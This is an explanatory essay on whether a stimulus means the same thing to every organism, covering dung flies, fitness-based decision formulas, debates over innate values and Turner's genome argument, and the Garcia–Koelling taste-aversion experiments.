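# Do stimuli mean the same thing to every organism, or does meaning depend on evolved design?

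## What it means for a stimulus to have a meaning

A stimulus is a physical event or object that an organism's sensors can detect, such as a smell, a passing shadow or a heap of dung. Different organisms respond to the same stimulus in different ways, and biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the right response depends on the surroundings, the organism's make-up, or the relation between them. Engineers who build artificial agents face a version of the same question, because somebody has to decide which detected events the machine should seek and which it should avoid.

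### Dung, a person and a fly

In *Evolutionary Psychology*, a primer on the study of the mind as a product of evolution, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) compare a person with a dung fly. Both can see and smell dung. For the person, dung is a source of contagious disease, so the person should move away from the smell. A female fly should head for the dung, land on it and lay her eggs. Her larvae should eat it. A male fly should buzz around the pile and try to mate.

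The yellow dung fly, *Scathophaga stercoraria*, is a good species to check the primer's example against, since the primer does not name one. It is common on cattle pastures across the cooler parts of the northern hemisphere. *A Review of the Natural History and Laboratory Culture Methods* (Blanckenhorn, Pemberton and colleagues, 2010) supports most of the example. Males spend most of their time on or around fresh pats, and a single pat can attract up to 400 of them. A female arrives, mates for about 20 to 50 minutes, lays 30 to 90 eggs in the dung and leaves. The larvae hatch within a day or two, burrow in and feed.

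Female yellow dung flies spend most of their time in the vegetation around the dung, hunting small insects and drinking nectar, and come to the dung only to lay eggs. Cosmides and Tooby are therefore wrong to explain the males' presence by saying that females "hang out near piles of dung". It still makes sense for males to be at a fresh pat, because females will come to it. Sources disagree about what the larvae eat. The species account *Scathophaga stercoraria* describes them as predators of other insect larvae inside the pat, whereas Blanckenhorn and colleagues describe them as dung feeders. In both accounts the larva has to be in the dung to get its food, so the disagreement doesn't affect the example.

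Even among these flies, the value of dung changes with the fly's sex, life stage and current condition, and with the age of the dung. Pats stop attracting them within an hour or two of hitting the ground. A female who has just laid has no further use for the pat she was flying towards an hour earlier.

### Indication, worth and behaviour

The word "meaning" can refer to what a stimulus indicates, what it is worth to the organism, or how the organism responds to it. The dung example lets us distinguish these three senses.

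A stimulus indicates something when the two tend to occur together. The smell of dung indicates dung upwind. It also indicates germs, because dung often carries them, and on a pasture in the right season it indicates that female flies are on their way. None of these relationships is good or bad in itself, and they hold for both a person and a fly in the same field.

A thing's worth is the difference it makes to a particular organism. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person. The leaves offer nothing to a koala that is full and wants to mate. They are the same leaves in each case, but their worth depends on the animal, its state and the action it is about to take.

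Behaviour can diverge from both. A farmer who finds the smell of manure foul may still spend the morning shovelling it because the crop earns money. Male and female flies both approach a dung pat, so the approach alone doesn't show that the female gains a place for her larvae to develop while the male gains a chance to mate.

Indication also depends partly on the organism, because organisms have different senses. Prakash and colleagues imagine two creatures that forage for the same food and see only two shades of grey. The first sees light grey when there is a lot of food and dark grey when there is less. The second sees light grey when there is a middling amount and dark grey when there is either a great deal or very little. Dark grey therefore indicates different things to the two creatures, even though the food in front of them is the same. Which creature does better depends on how the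 food affects it. If more is always better, the first can feed reliably by colour. If a middling amount is best and too much is harmful, the first struggles and the second thrives. Prakash and colleagues argue from cases like this that natural selection almost never favours senses that mirror the structure of the world. Other researchers dispute that conclusion, but the example does not depend on it.

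For this question, the meaning of a stimulus is best taken as what it indicates to a particular organism and its value to that organism. Behaviour is evidence about that meaning, and so is valence, the psychologists' term for whether an organism treats a stimulus as attractive or aversive.

### Natural selection, fitness and primary value

Natural selection provides a measure of what a stimulus is worth to an organism. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with a hypothetical ancestor whose neural circuits made dung smell sweet. He would eat dung whenever he passed some, and he would catch more diseases than his neighbours. When ill, he would be too tired to find much food or look for a mate, and he might die young. He would leave fewer children than a person whose circuits made dung repellent. Since children's circuits tend to resemble those of their parents, dung-eaters would make up a smaller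 share of each generation until none remained.

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they inherit some of their differences, and that those differences affect reproduction. Survival matters only insofar as it helps reproduction. A circuit that leads mothers to risk death for their children can spread, even though it shortens those mothers' lives, if enough additional children survive to have children of their own.

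Fitness is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes. *A theory of consciousness*, which relates consciousness to an organism's own estimate of its fitness, treats fitness as a forward-looking propensity that changes with the organism's circumstances and health, while actual survival and reproduction vary by chance around the expected value. A fly that lays its eggs in a good, fresh cowpat has acted well by this measure even if a cow treads on the pat a minute later.

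Biologists call the functional parts of an organism adaptations, according to *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*. Evolutionary psychologists count brain circuits among them, along with eyes and livers. An adaptation exists because it helped ancestors deal with a recurring problem that affected how many offspring they had. Some abilities are by-products of adaptations rather than adaptations themselves. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of surfing, which people can do because their ancestors evolved a fine sense of balance for walking on two legs. An organism's evolved design is all the reliably developing organisation of its body and nervous system that selection has shaped to deal with recurring problems.

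A primary value is something that an organism seeks or avoids without having learned to do so from its links to other valued things. The taste of sugar is the usual candidate. Money is not a primary value, because people learn to value it for what it buys. The story of the dung-eater assumes that revulsion at dung is a primary value in humans too, and that the circuits for it pass from parent to child. The story by itself is not evidence for this empirical claim.

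### Two standards of appropriateness

Whether the man who finds dung delicious should eat it depends on the standard used to judge him. Under the fitness standard, a response is appropriate if it raises fitness for an organism with that body and way of life, so he should leave the dung alone. Under the standard of his own valuation, a response is appropriate if it serves what he is built to seek, so he should eat it.

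A person's neural circuits determine what he likes, but whether dung makes him ill depends on his gut, his immune system and the germs in the dung. If he were given the dung fly's preferences, he would like dung at once, but his risk of infection from it would not change. Cosmides and Tooby say in the primer that a designer of brains could in principle link any stimulus to any behaviour, and could make a person who sets the table on smelling fresh dung. This is true of behaviour and liking, but it does not follow that every such link would be equally appropriate by the fitness standard. Their account of how the dung-eaters died out requires that some links be more appropriate than others.

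Selection tends to bring the two standards together, but only for the conditions in which it took place. An essay on the site Read the Sequences illustrates this with chocolate, borrowing Tooby and Cosmides's description of organisms as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Human taste buds suit a past of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now live with cheap chocolate and constant advertising. They really do like chocolate, and eating it satisfies that liking, whatever its effect on their health or number of descendants.

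Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist, calls the maximisation of fitness "B-rationality", with B for biology, and notes in a set of lecture slides that fitness, unlike utility in economics, is defined in advance. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. If every choice were interpreted this way, anything an organism did would serve its own valuation, and the standard of utility maximisation would rule out no behaviour. Using that standard requires independent evidence of what the organism seeks, such as its choices in other situations or the way its nervous system works.

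A couple who use contraception may be acting sensibly judged by what they value, but badly judged by the fitness standard. Neither standard is a moral one, and nothing in biology obliges the couple to prefer the fitness standard.

### A formula for the best act

The fitness standard can take a precise form. Let s be the stimulus, d the organism's body and way of life, w a possible state of the world and a an act. The best act is the one that maximises

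Σ (over all w) P(w | s, d) × F(a, w, d)

P(w | s, d) is the probability that the world is in state w when an organism of kind d registers stimulus s. F(a, w, d) is the fitness that act a brings to such an organism in that state. Multiplying the two for each state and adding the results gives the act's expected fitness, which can then be compared with that of other acts. The probabilities are the real frequencies in the organism's environment, whatever the organism may believe about them.

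The formula above uses familiar ingredients. In *Bayesian natural selection and the evolution of perceptual systems*, Geisler and Diehl (2002) had already replaced utility with fitness in statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) write fitness as a function of the world, the organism, its state and its type of action. They describe a strategy that weights each payoff by the probability of the world state given what the organism senses. Their organisms choose between territories rather than acts, and they use a separate variable for conditions such as hunger. Here d includes such temporary conditions but excludes the organism's likes and dislikes, so the man with the fly's preferences still has a human d.

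A stimulus has a fixed meaning, in the strict sense, when the best act is the same for every d. The payoffs below are invented to show how the calculation works, and their units are arbitrary. The stimulus is the smell of fresh dung, and the dung carries germs that infect humans with a probability of 0.3.

| Organism | Act | Payoff with germs (0.3) | Payoff without germs (0.7) | Expected fitness |
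|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Make contact | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Person | Keep away | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Female fly ready to lay | Make contact | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Female fly ready to lay | Keep away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person does best to keep away from dung, even though that means a small detour, while a fly does best to make contact with it. Dung therefore has no fixed meaning. A man with the fly's preferences would rank the acts by the fly's numbers and choose contact, which would give him −3 instead of the −1 he would get by keeping away.

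The best act depends on the surroundings as well as the body. If the probability of germs fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the person's expected loss from contact would be only 0.5, less than the loss from the detour, so contact would become the best act even though the person had not changed. The switch happens at a probability of 0.1.

A falling rock gives a different result. The stimulus is now a dark shape growing quickly overhead, and the rock has a 0.5 probability of hitting the spot where the organism is standing. These payoffs are invented too.

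| Organism | Act | Payoff if the rock hits (0.5) | Payoff if it misses (0.5) | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Stay | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| Person | Move aside | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fly | Stay | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Fly | Move aside | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The best act for both organisms is to move, although staying put is worse for one than for the other. A stimulus can therefore have a fixed meaning in the strict sense even when its value varies between organisms.

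Two organisms are not enough to show that a stimulus means the same thing to every organism. A barnacle cannot move aside, and a single exception defeats a claim about every organism. Whether organisms do the same thing also depends on how we describe their acts. A person stepping sideways and a fly taking off are doing the same thing only under a fairly loose description. No two species ever do the same thing under a very exact description, but they always do under a very loose one, such as "do whatever is good for you". The claim that a stimulus means the same thing to every organism therefore has content only once we specify which organisms it covers and how finely to distinguish their acts.

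### Three positions

People on all sides of the dispute could accept this arithmetic. They disagree about which part of it matters most and whether the right standard is fitness or the organism's own valuation.

Cosmides and Tooby hold that evolved design gives stimuli their value, because the environment alone does not specify which behaviour is appropriate. The opposing view is that the environment determines the right response, and that organisms can learn it from the consequences of their behaviour. A relational view holds that meaning lies in the fit between an organism and its surroundings. Its central term is "affordance", which refers to what an object allows a given organism to do.

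## The view that evolved design gives stimuli their value

The psychologist William James defended an early version of this view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that Cosmides and Tooby quote in their primer. He thought a broody hen would find it monstrous that some creatures don't care for a nestful of eggs, because to her the eggs are a "never-to-be-too-much-sat-upon object". In his account, a lion is just as certain of the lioness's appeal. Like the hen, people rarely question their own reactions, such as smiling at what pleases them or feeling their hearts race in front of a crowd.

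James called these tendencies instincts. Cosmides and Tooby take the term to mean, roughly, specialised neural circuits that evolved in a species and that all its members share. James held that people behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts. This contradicts the common opinion, then and now, that instinct rules other animals while reason rules people. People overlook their instincts because the circuits work so quickly and easily, which Cosmides and Tooby call "instinct blindness".

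To the hen, the attraction seems to belong to the eggs. This illustrates what it is like to have a value, but not where the value came from. A person who grew up eating a pungent cheese may find its appeal just as obvious, although he had to get used to it as a child. Finding a response obvious is therefore not evidence that it is an instinct.

### From possible circuits to actual ones

Cosmides and Tooby explain where such values come from by starting with their claim that a circuit could link any stimulus to any behaviour. If so, the stimulus alone cannot explain the response, and we also have to explain why the animal has this circuit and not another, which they attribute to natural selection.

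The claim about possible circuits needs a small restriction, because a circuit can respond only to differences that the animal's sensors detect. No rewiring of the brain would make a person flee from a gas her nose cannot detect. Within that limit, the claim is hard to dispute, because if a person and a dung fly respond differently to the same cowpat, something about the two of them must differ.

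The difference need not have evolved, though. If one brother grows up on a farm and the other in a city, they may react differently to the smell of manure. That difference is also in their brains, but it comes from experience. Every theory of behaviour needs circuits between the senses and the muscles, including theories on which animals learn nearly everything. Selection may have built a particular circuit directly, or it may have built a general learner that later acquired the circuit.

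The story of the dung-eater, which Cosmides and Tooby use to explain human revulsion, is consistent with people either inheriting that revulsion or learning it. Selection can explain a specific link between the smell of dung and recoil only if people once inherited differences in that link. If our ancestors learned to avoid dung from their parents, or from falling ill, selection would have favoured good learners, and each person would have learned the revulsion individually. A defender of the evolutionary view therefore has to show that learning alone could not have produced the revulsion.

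### Why a learner needs some values to start with

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, attempt to show that evolved design gives stimuli their value. They start from a stalemate over language. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language without built-in help. Tooby and colleagues think many psychologists remained unpersuaded because grammatical patterns seem to be present in the speech that children hear, so a sceptic can always hope that somebody will one day describe a general learner able to find them. Nobody can refute that idea until the learner is described. To avoid this problem, Tooby and colleagues looked for something that animals have but could not get by observing the world, and they settled on value.

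The philosopher David Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Tooby and colleagues extend his point to brains. The senses detect shapes, sounds and smells, but not how good or bad anything is. A learner with only general procedures, such as logic and the association of events that occur together, might discover that illness follows contact with dung and that death sometimes follows illness, but it would never discover that death is bad. If animals value things, some of their values must come from their own make-up, and Tooby and colleagues attribute those values to natural selection.

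Proponents of this view give the example of an infant that four organisms treat differently. One cares for it, another wants to eat it, a parasite lives on it, and a fourth has to go around it. The first three cases illustrate the view well enough, but the fourth is weaker. A solid body obstructs anything that tries to pass, including the infant's own mother, so the detour depends as much on physics as on the creature's brain.

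The value of a stimulus can also vary within a species. Suppose a man is one woman's husband and another's father. His wife is sexually attracted to him, while his daughter finds the idea of sex with him repellent. Evolved design alone can't explain this difference, because the two women have largely the same design. They differ in their relationship to the man and their history with him. Their shared design must therefore work like a rule that uses information about kinship or upbringing to assign him a value.

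Whether value is absent from the world depends on the standard. By the standard of fitness, the value of dung to a person is a fact about germs and guts that a scientist could measure. Tooby and colleagues mean value from the valuer's point of view, and in that sense their claim that value is absent from the world holds up. Suppose a learner with no values somehow worked out that eating dung would leave it with three fewer grandchildren. It would still not care how many grandchildren it had. Bodily signals such as hunger don't supply the missing value either. Low blood sugar is only information until something in the animal treats it as bad, and whatever does so is already a built-in value.

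Hume's point is about what follows logically, but brains do not have to work logically. A head injury could leave an animal with a new craving that it neither inherited nor learned. Such accidents cannot explain why nearly all members of a species come to want food, mates and safety. Values that develop so reliably and serve the animal so well are either built in or derived from other values that are built in.

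A child could take her values from other people only if she were already disposed to copy them, and that disposition is itself a starting value. Tooby and colleagues also doubt that copying could account for many of her values. Members of a social species have conflicting interests, so an animal that simply adopted its neighbours' values would lose out to them. Under their proposed "social learnability test", a child cannot have acquired a motivation from the people around her if they resist it. For example, children refuse foods that their parents urge on them, and many adolescents at religious schools do not adopt the attitude to premarital sex that their teachers recommend.

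This test rules out the influence of the people doing the urging, but not the influence of friends. It also doesn't show that each resisted value has its own built-in source, since a child who likes sugar may refuse cabbage without having any inborn attitude toward cabbage.

Tooby and colleagues write that there must be an "irreducible core set" of built-in procedures for assigning value, or the system could not get started. They acknowledge that their argument leaves the size of this set open, and say the real debate is about how large it is. A learner with a single built-in value would satisfy Hume's point. Many learning theorists already allow for several such values, since the standard account of conditioning starts from rewards and punishments that work without training.

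### How many values are built in

Tooby and colleagues suggest a way to count an animal's motivational domains. Two areas of life are separate domains if the standards that the animal uses in them could not both develop from the same built-in set. To show how badly shared standards would work, they imagine a program that chooses food for its kindness and friends for their flavour and calories.

By this test, people do not need a separate love of walking, because walking gets them to other things they want. They do need a built-in measure of effort, which would explain why a person will walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles. Feeding and sex each need their own standards. For food alone, Tooby and colleagues list responses to salt, sweet, bitter, sour and savoury tastes, avoidance of putrid smells, memory of past illness, stage of pregnancy and "scores of other factors".

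Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, had already given several reasons to expect a large set. What counts as a mistake differs from one area to another. Having sex with a close relative lowers fitness, but so does refusing to help one, so a learner who generalised from avoiding the first to avoiding helping would make a mistake. A learner with no built-in guidance would also have too many options to consider. With ten possible acts at each of five steps, it would face 100,000 sequences. Finally, many effects on fitness appear only over generations, so no individual lives long enough to observe them, but natural selection in effect adds them up across many lives.

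Help between relatives is their clearest example of an effect that nobody could observe. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help relatives can spread only if it follows the rule

C < r × B

C is how much reproduction the helper loses, and B is how much the relative gains. The relatedness r is the probability that the relative shares the helper's design feature through common descent, which is ½ for full siblings.

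Suppose a woman's help would bring her brother a benefit of 10. By Hamilton's rule, she should help if the cost to her is below 5. Their mother is equally related to both, so the mother's fitness gains from the help at any cost below 10. The brother's fitness gains at any cost below 20, because a cost to his sister counts only half as much for him. At a cost of 7, her mother and brother would both gain from pressing her to help, but giving in would lower her own fitness. She can't learn her own threshold from anything she sees, and the people best placed to teach her would benefit from teaching her a higher one.

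Cosmides and Tooby conclude from arguments like these that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms. The philosopher Richard Samuels disagrees, arguing in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* that one general reasoning mechanism could draw on a built-in store of information about each subject. He calls this the library model. The store could include what counts as an error in each subject, and even Hamilton's rule.

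Samuels's objection matters a great deal for how the mind is organized but much less for where value comes from, because the contents of the library would still belong to the organism's evolved design. To explain motivation, the library would also have to contain goals as well as facts. Samuels describes the stored knowledge as representations that are true or false and that do nothing until some mechanism uses them. By Hume's argument, a mind that contained only truths could know Hamilton's rule perfectly and have no inclination to follow it.

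David Buller, another philosopher, raises a more serious problem for a large set of built-in values. Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 1994 that a woman who chose a mate with the taste preferences she used for food would choose a very strange one. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, Buller replies that they confuse the solution to a problem with the mechanism that finds it, because a single mechanism can produce different standards for food and for mates. For example, a girl who learns by copying might see her parents choose plump, juicy peaches and do the same. When she later looks for a partner, copying leads her to choose men the way other women do.

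Buller offers this only as an illustration and does not believe that people learn everything by imitation. But it shows that adults can differ in their standards without having differed at birth. It doesn't explain where the first people in the chain got their standards, since there would have been nothing to copy if nobody had ever preferred one peach to another. A built-in taste for sugar could have started the chain. Or people who copied poor choosers might have died more often, so that the better customs survived. Hamilton's rule is harder to learn by copying, because the people a child is most likely to copy also have an interest in how much she helps them.

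Buller himself proposes that the brain has a few learning biases and is shaped heavily by experience. Infants attend to any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they do not prefer real faces to the blobs. Skilled face recognition develops gradually from this crude bias. According to Buller, genes direct the growth of a surplus of connections between brain cells, and activity, mostly from the senses, then determines which survive. He compares the result to the immune system, in which the process that makes antibodies is an adaptation, but an adult's particular antibodies depend on the germs she has been exposed to.

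The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's account also combines a few inherited systems with a great deal of learning. In *Human Brain Evolution*, Panksepp (2015) described the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as "born empty of contents". He placed the inherited specialisations in older regions beneath it that humans share with other mammals. He counted at least seven emotional systems in these regions: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. *The Seven Sins of Evolutionary Psychology* (2000) makes the related argument that these ancient circuits and the newer general-purpose brain can together produce many of the abilities that evolutionary psychologists attribute to separate modules.

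Panksepp's seven systems and the "hundreds or thousands" of modules that Buller quotes as Tooby and Cosmides's estimate are counts of different things. An animal that fears both loud noises and heights without having learned to has two primary values within one fear system. Panksepp's seven also leave out hunger and disgust, so even on his view they cannot be a full list of what a mammal seeks and avoids without learning.

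The case for a large set succeeds only in part. Feeding and mating seem to need separate starting points, since a full stomach gives an animal no information about which mate to choose. Beyond a handful of such cases, the argument from Hume is unpersuasive, because a learner with a few values can derive others from regularities it can observe, such as the link between a smell and later sickness. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* allows that general learning can serve evolved goals by forming new associations, alongside more specialised forms of learning.

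Whether a particular starting set is enough is then the same kind of question as whether a general learner could acquire grammar. Tooby and colleagues say that nobody can prove that learners are inadequate when nobody has specified them. Yet they assert that no possible core set could yield standards for food, danger, mates, children and status together. Their examples of kind food and tasty friends show that adults judge food and friends by different standards, which Buller accepts. Their suggestion for how to proceed is better. They would add a value to the inventory only when known forms of learning cannot derive the behaviour from the values already on it. They acknowledge that psychologists have not got very far with such an inventory.

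### Crude cues and the snake

A built-in value must apply to something the animal can identify. For example, selection cannot make an animal prefer to keep its distance from snakes unless the animal can tell snakes from other things. Tooby and colleagues regard even a rough ability to do this as an innate concept.

Tooby and colleagues use the term "minimal sufficient specification" for the simplest machinery that can recognise the right things by some feature that stayed constant during the species' evolution. In principle, sexual attraction could begin with one sensory cue that reliably separates males from females and a switch that determines which sex is attractive. Once the cue has sorted people into two groups, learning can build up a much richer idea of each. But Tooby and colleagues think that human attraction relies on many built-in criteria, since with only one switch all members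 of the preferred sex would be equally attractive.

Their fullest example is a system for avoiding snakes. One part uses shape and movement to label something as a snake. Another represents the distance between the snake and whatever the animal wants to protect, such as itself or its child. A third rates closer distances as worse. This scale applies only to snakes, but the animal must weigh the result against its other concerns, because a parent may need to approach a python that has seized her child. The system also triggers fear, which prepares the heart, hormones and attention for action. Aversion presumably fades after harmless encounters and rises after a bite or, as experiments they cite suggest, after seeing others show fear of a snake.

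An animal with an evolved system for avoiding snakes never has to imagine being bitten. Tooby and colleagues think it more likely that being near a snake feels more unpleasant the closer the snake is. Suppose, for illustration, that the unpleasantness of a snake x metres away is k ÷ x, where k depends on the person's past experience. Someone with a k of 10 finds a snake at two metres as unpleasant as someone with a k of 2 finds one at 40 centimetres. In this example, experience changes the strength of the aversion, but it does not supply the cue that identifies a snake or make nearness bad instead of good.

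This is an analysis of what a snake-avoiding animal would need, and Tooby and colleagues present several of its details as guesses. They offer some evidence that general learning does not fully explain fears. Children in American cities seldom develop fears of cars, stoves and stairs, which injure people there, but often fear snakes, spiders, the dark, wild animals and skeletons. A learner that relied only on local injuries should show the opposite pattern. Skeletons fit this argument less well, because it is hard to see why children would have an evolved cue for them, and stories could easily have made them frightening. Stories may also have contributed to the other fears.

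### Can genes attach a value to a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an artificial intelligence researcher, doubts that genes can specify many of the values on Tooby and colleagues' list. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) begins with the engineering problem of building a machine that values trees. Before training, the designer cannot write a rule that reads the machine's estimate of how many trees there are, because she doesn't know where in the trained network the concept of a tree will form or how the network will encode it.

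Turner argues that genes likewise cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and then makes her afraid, because people learn the concept of death and it probably doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. He says the same of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, being swindled or somebody else's higher status. But he accepts that genes could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the eye, because the nerve cells of the senses lie in predictable places.

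Turner's objection casts doubt on how many values genes can supply, but it doesn't refute the argument from Hume, since he also assumes that genes supply some reward circuitry. Tooby and colleagues write that our evolved make-up must in some sense know that social approval is better than disapproval and that a partner's sex with a rival is worse than fidelity. These values concern much the same things that Turner believes genes cannot reach.

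Turner considers whether evolution could get round the obstacle because each concept might form in roughly the same position relative to others in every brain, which would let genes aim a circuit at that position. He replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. In their brains, a circuit aimed at the usual position of the concept "person" would miss, so they would lack whatever concern for others it normally produced. Yet blind people do care about others. Turner concedes that this rules out only one possible mechanism. He first put the chance that evolution found another at under 4 per cent, raised it to about 8 per cent after a conversation, and later cut it to 3. These figures express his own confidence and were not calculated.

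Minimal sufficient specification provides a reply, because a crude cue could guide the formation of a concept that genes cannot locate. Several people who commented on Turner's post make similar arguments without using the term, and one gives the example of imprinting. A young chick follows large moving things that stay nearby, which are almost always its parents. As it follows them it learns what they look like, and eventually it will follow nothing else. Until then the chick is easily fooled, and it may attach itself to a person or even a glider.

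Other commenters note that animals regulated hunger and danger through bodily chemistry long before they had a neocortex, and suggest that newer parts of the brain may learn to predict those older signals. The sight of an armed stranger could then set off an ancient fear response, even though no gene specifies anything about weapons. Another suggestion is that genes might pick out a concept by example. In a deliberately simple version, they encode a few images of trees and attach a value to whichever brain cell responds to them most strongly.

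Turner accepts that imprinting happens but denies that it answers his objection, because the chick responds to something it can see. He cannot think of any cue that would reliably pick out "someone's cheating me". A commenter offers a similar account of jealousy, in which attraction first fixes a person's attention on someone, whose smiles, glances and tone of voice towards a third person then provoke jealousy. This might work, but nobody in the exchange offers evidence that it does.

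The reply therefore works for snakes, sweet foods and faces, where a simple sensory cue could have accompanied the right thing throughout a species' evolution. It is much weaker for infidelity and cheating. Even where it works, it attaches the built-in value to the cue rather than to the thing itself. The chick's primary value is for large moving things, and its attachment to its mother is learned. A person with the snake system has a primary aversion to certain shapes and movements, and only learning can extend it to the word "snake" on a warning sign. The built-in part could be even smaller. Another commenter describes a theory that people have no inborn fear of snakes. On this theory, snake-like shapes only attract people's attention, which makes them more likely to learn a fear of snakes than of other things.

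Some of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the same facts, such as a chick's attachment to its mother. Tooby and colleagues would call it innate, because they apply the word to any trait that develops reliably across the species' normal range of environments. They reject the idea that genes alone encode anything. Buller, who counts as innate only what genes specify, would call the attachment a by-product of the chick's ability to learn. A reply on Turner's side of the discussion would class it as "indirectly specified", because it depends on both the genes and the usual surroundings.

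A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, guesses that describing our inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. If that guess is roughly right, people inherit far more than a few general drives but still learn most of what they value.

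## The view that the environment settles the right response

On the environmental view, the right response for an animal is settled by facts about its surroundings, such as whether a patch of ground has snakes in it or whether a plant will feed the animal or make it ill. In one form of the view, each animal learns the right response from experience. In the other, natural selection fits each species to its surroundings over many generations.

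### Learning from experience

The physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that dogs salivated at a sound if food had regularly followed it. Psychologists call this classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning. B. F. Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often an animal repeats it. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often, and Skinner called anything that has this effect a reinforcer.

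Pavlov and John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, believed that the basic laws of learning were much the same in all animals, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this general-process learning theory. If it were true, psychologists could work out the laws by studying rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys, and then apply them to people.

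The theory went together with equipotentiality, the assumption that an animal can link any stimulus to any outcome equally easily. The learning researcher Gregory Kimble came close to this in 1956, when he wrote that almost anything an animal can do could be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive. His claim was weaker, because a link can be possible but hard to form.

General laws of learning could explain why dung means different things to people who inherit the same kind of brain. A child who often falls ill after touching dung will learn to avoid it, while a child whose family burns dried dung as fuel will learn to collect it. Through the same process, each child learns a response that suits where she lives. Cain describes a similar argument about knowledge in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. People live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic, and it is hard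 to see how specialised mental equipment that evolved on the African savannah could support life in all those places.

Cain also reports an argument from simplicity, which the philosopher Jesse Prinz takes from John Locke. A theory with one way of acquiring knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. Cain answers that spiders don't learn to spin webs and trout don't learn where to lay their eggs. If human minds had no specialised inherited parts, they would differ from the nervous systems of other animals and from the rest of the human body. A theory that implies this difference may not be simpler.

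Skinner conceded that animals evolved their susceptibility to reinforcement rather than learning it. Food strengthens the behaviour that leads to it because ancestors who responded to food this way left more offspring. He agrees here with Tooby and colleagues, who argue that no animal could learn its first values from experience. Hay will reinforce a rabbit's behaviour but not a cat's, so what counts as a reward depends partly on the animal, although experimenters often describe a reward as something the environment provides, as many AI researchers do.

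After this concession, the first form of the environmental view is that an animal starts with a short list of evolved reinforcers and punishers, and its experience determines everything else it comes to seek or avoid.

### Taste and illness, light and shock

The psychologist John Garcia came across evidence against equipotentiality while studying low doses of radiation. Domjan recounts that Garcia's rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic water bottles and the cages had glass ones, so the rats might have been avoiding a slight difference in taste. When Garcia and his colleagues flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats reduced their drinking much more.

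Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared two kinds of cue and two kinds of punishment. Whenever a rat licked a spout, it tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Some rats then became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium, while others received a shock to the feet. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the rats that had received shocks did the reverse.

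A more noticeable taste would not predict the reversal, because both groups should then have avoided the taste more. Nor would illness being a worse punishment than shock, because the ill rats should then have shown stronger aversions to both cues.

Several journals rejected the paper, according to Garcia (1981). He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues, and got the same pattern. Another Macmillan textbook notes that Kimble later admitted that "half a thousand" scientific reports had proved his 1956 claim wrong.

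The original experiment had no control groups, a serious flaw that Domjan thinks few students hear about. In 1976 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that shock might make rats more wary of lights and noises in general, while illness might make them more wary of tastes. The rats could then behave as Garcia and Koelling described without having linked a particular cue to a particular punishment.

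Domjan and his student Van Miller found such an effect. Rats that had just been shocked avoided an unfamiliar light or noise but not an unfamiliar taste, while rats injected with lithium 35 minutes earlier did the reverse. But the wariness was gone by five minutes after a shock and by six hours after a lithium injection.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which general wariness could not produce the result. On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. The rat then received lithium, a shock or a harmless injection of salt water. On the second day, the rats given lithium got a shock and the rats given a shock got lithium, so both groups had now experienced both. On the sixth day, each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

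| Cue on the first day | Lithium straight afterwards | Shock straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of saccharin | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Flash of light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

A defender of the environmental view can reply that the rats may have been applying what they had learned earlier in life about which events go together, as the psychologist T. J. Testa suggested in 1974. Every meal gives a rat a taste followed by feelings in its gut, whereas sights and sounds are more likely to precede something that happens to its skin.

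Domjan and his colleagues tested this suggestion on rats with very little experience. Five-day-old pups cannot yet see or hear, so the experimenters used the feel of a cardboard floor in place of the light and noise. Illness gave the pups an aversion to saccharin but not to cardboard, and shock gave them an aversion to cardboard but not to saccharin. One-day-old pups showed the same pattern. Experience in the womb could still have played a part, though it is hard to see how it would have taught them to connect cardboard with shock. The experiment also leaves open how far adult rats learn their expectations about light and sound, since it tested neither.

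Adult rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness follows it by several hours, but the one-day-old pups learned only when the lithium injection came immediately after the taste. A 30-minute delay was too long. The ability to learn across a delay develops as the pups grow, at about the same pace as other forms of working memory.

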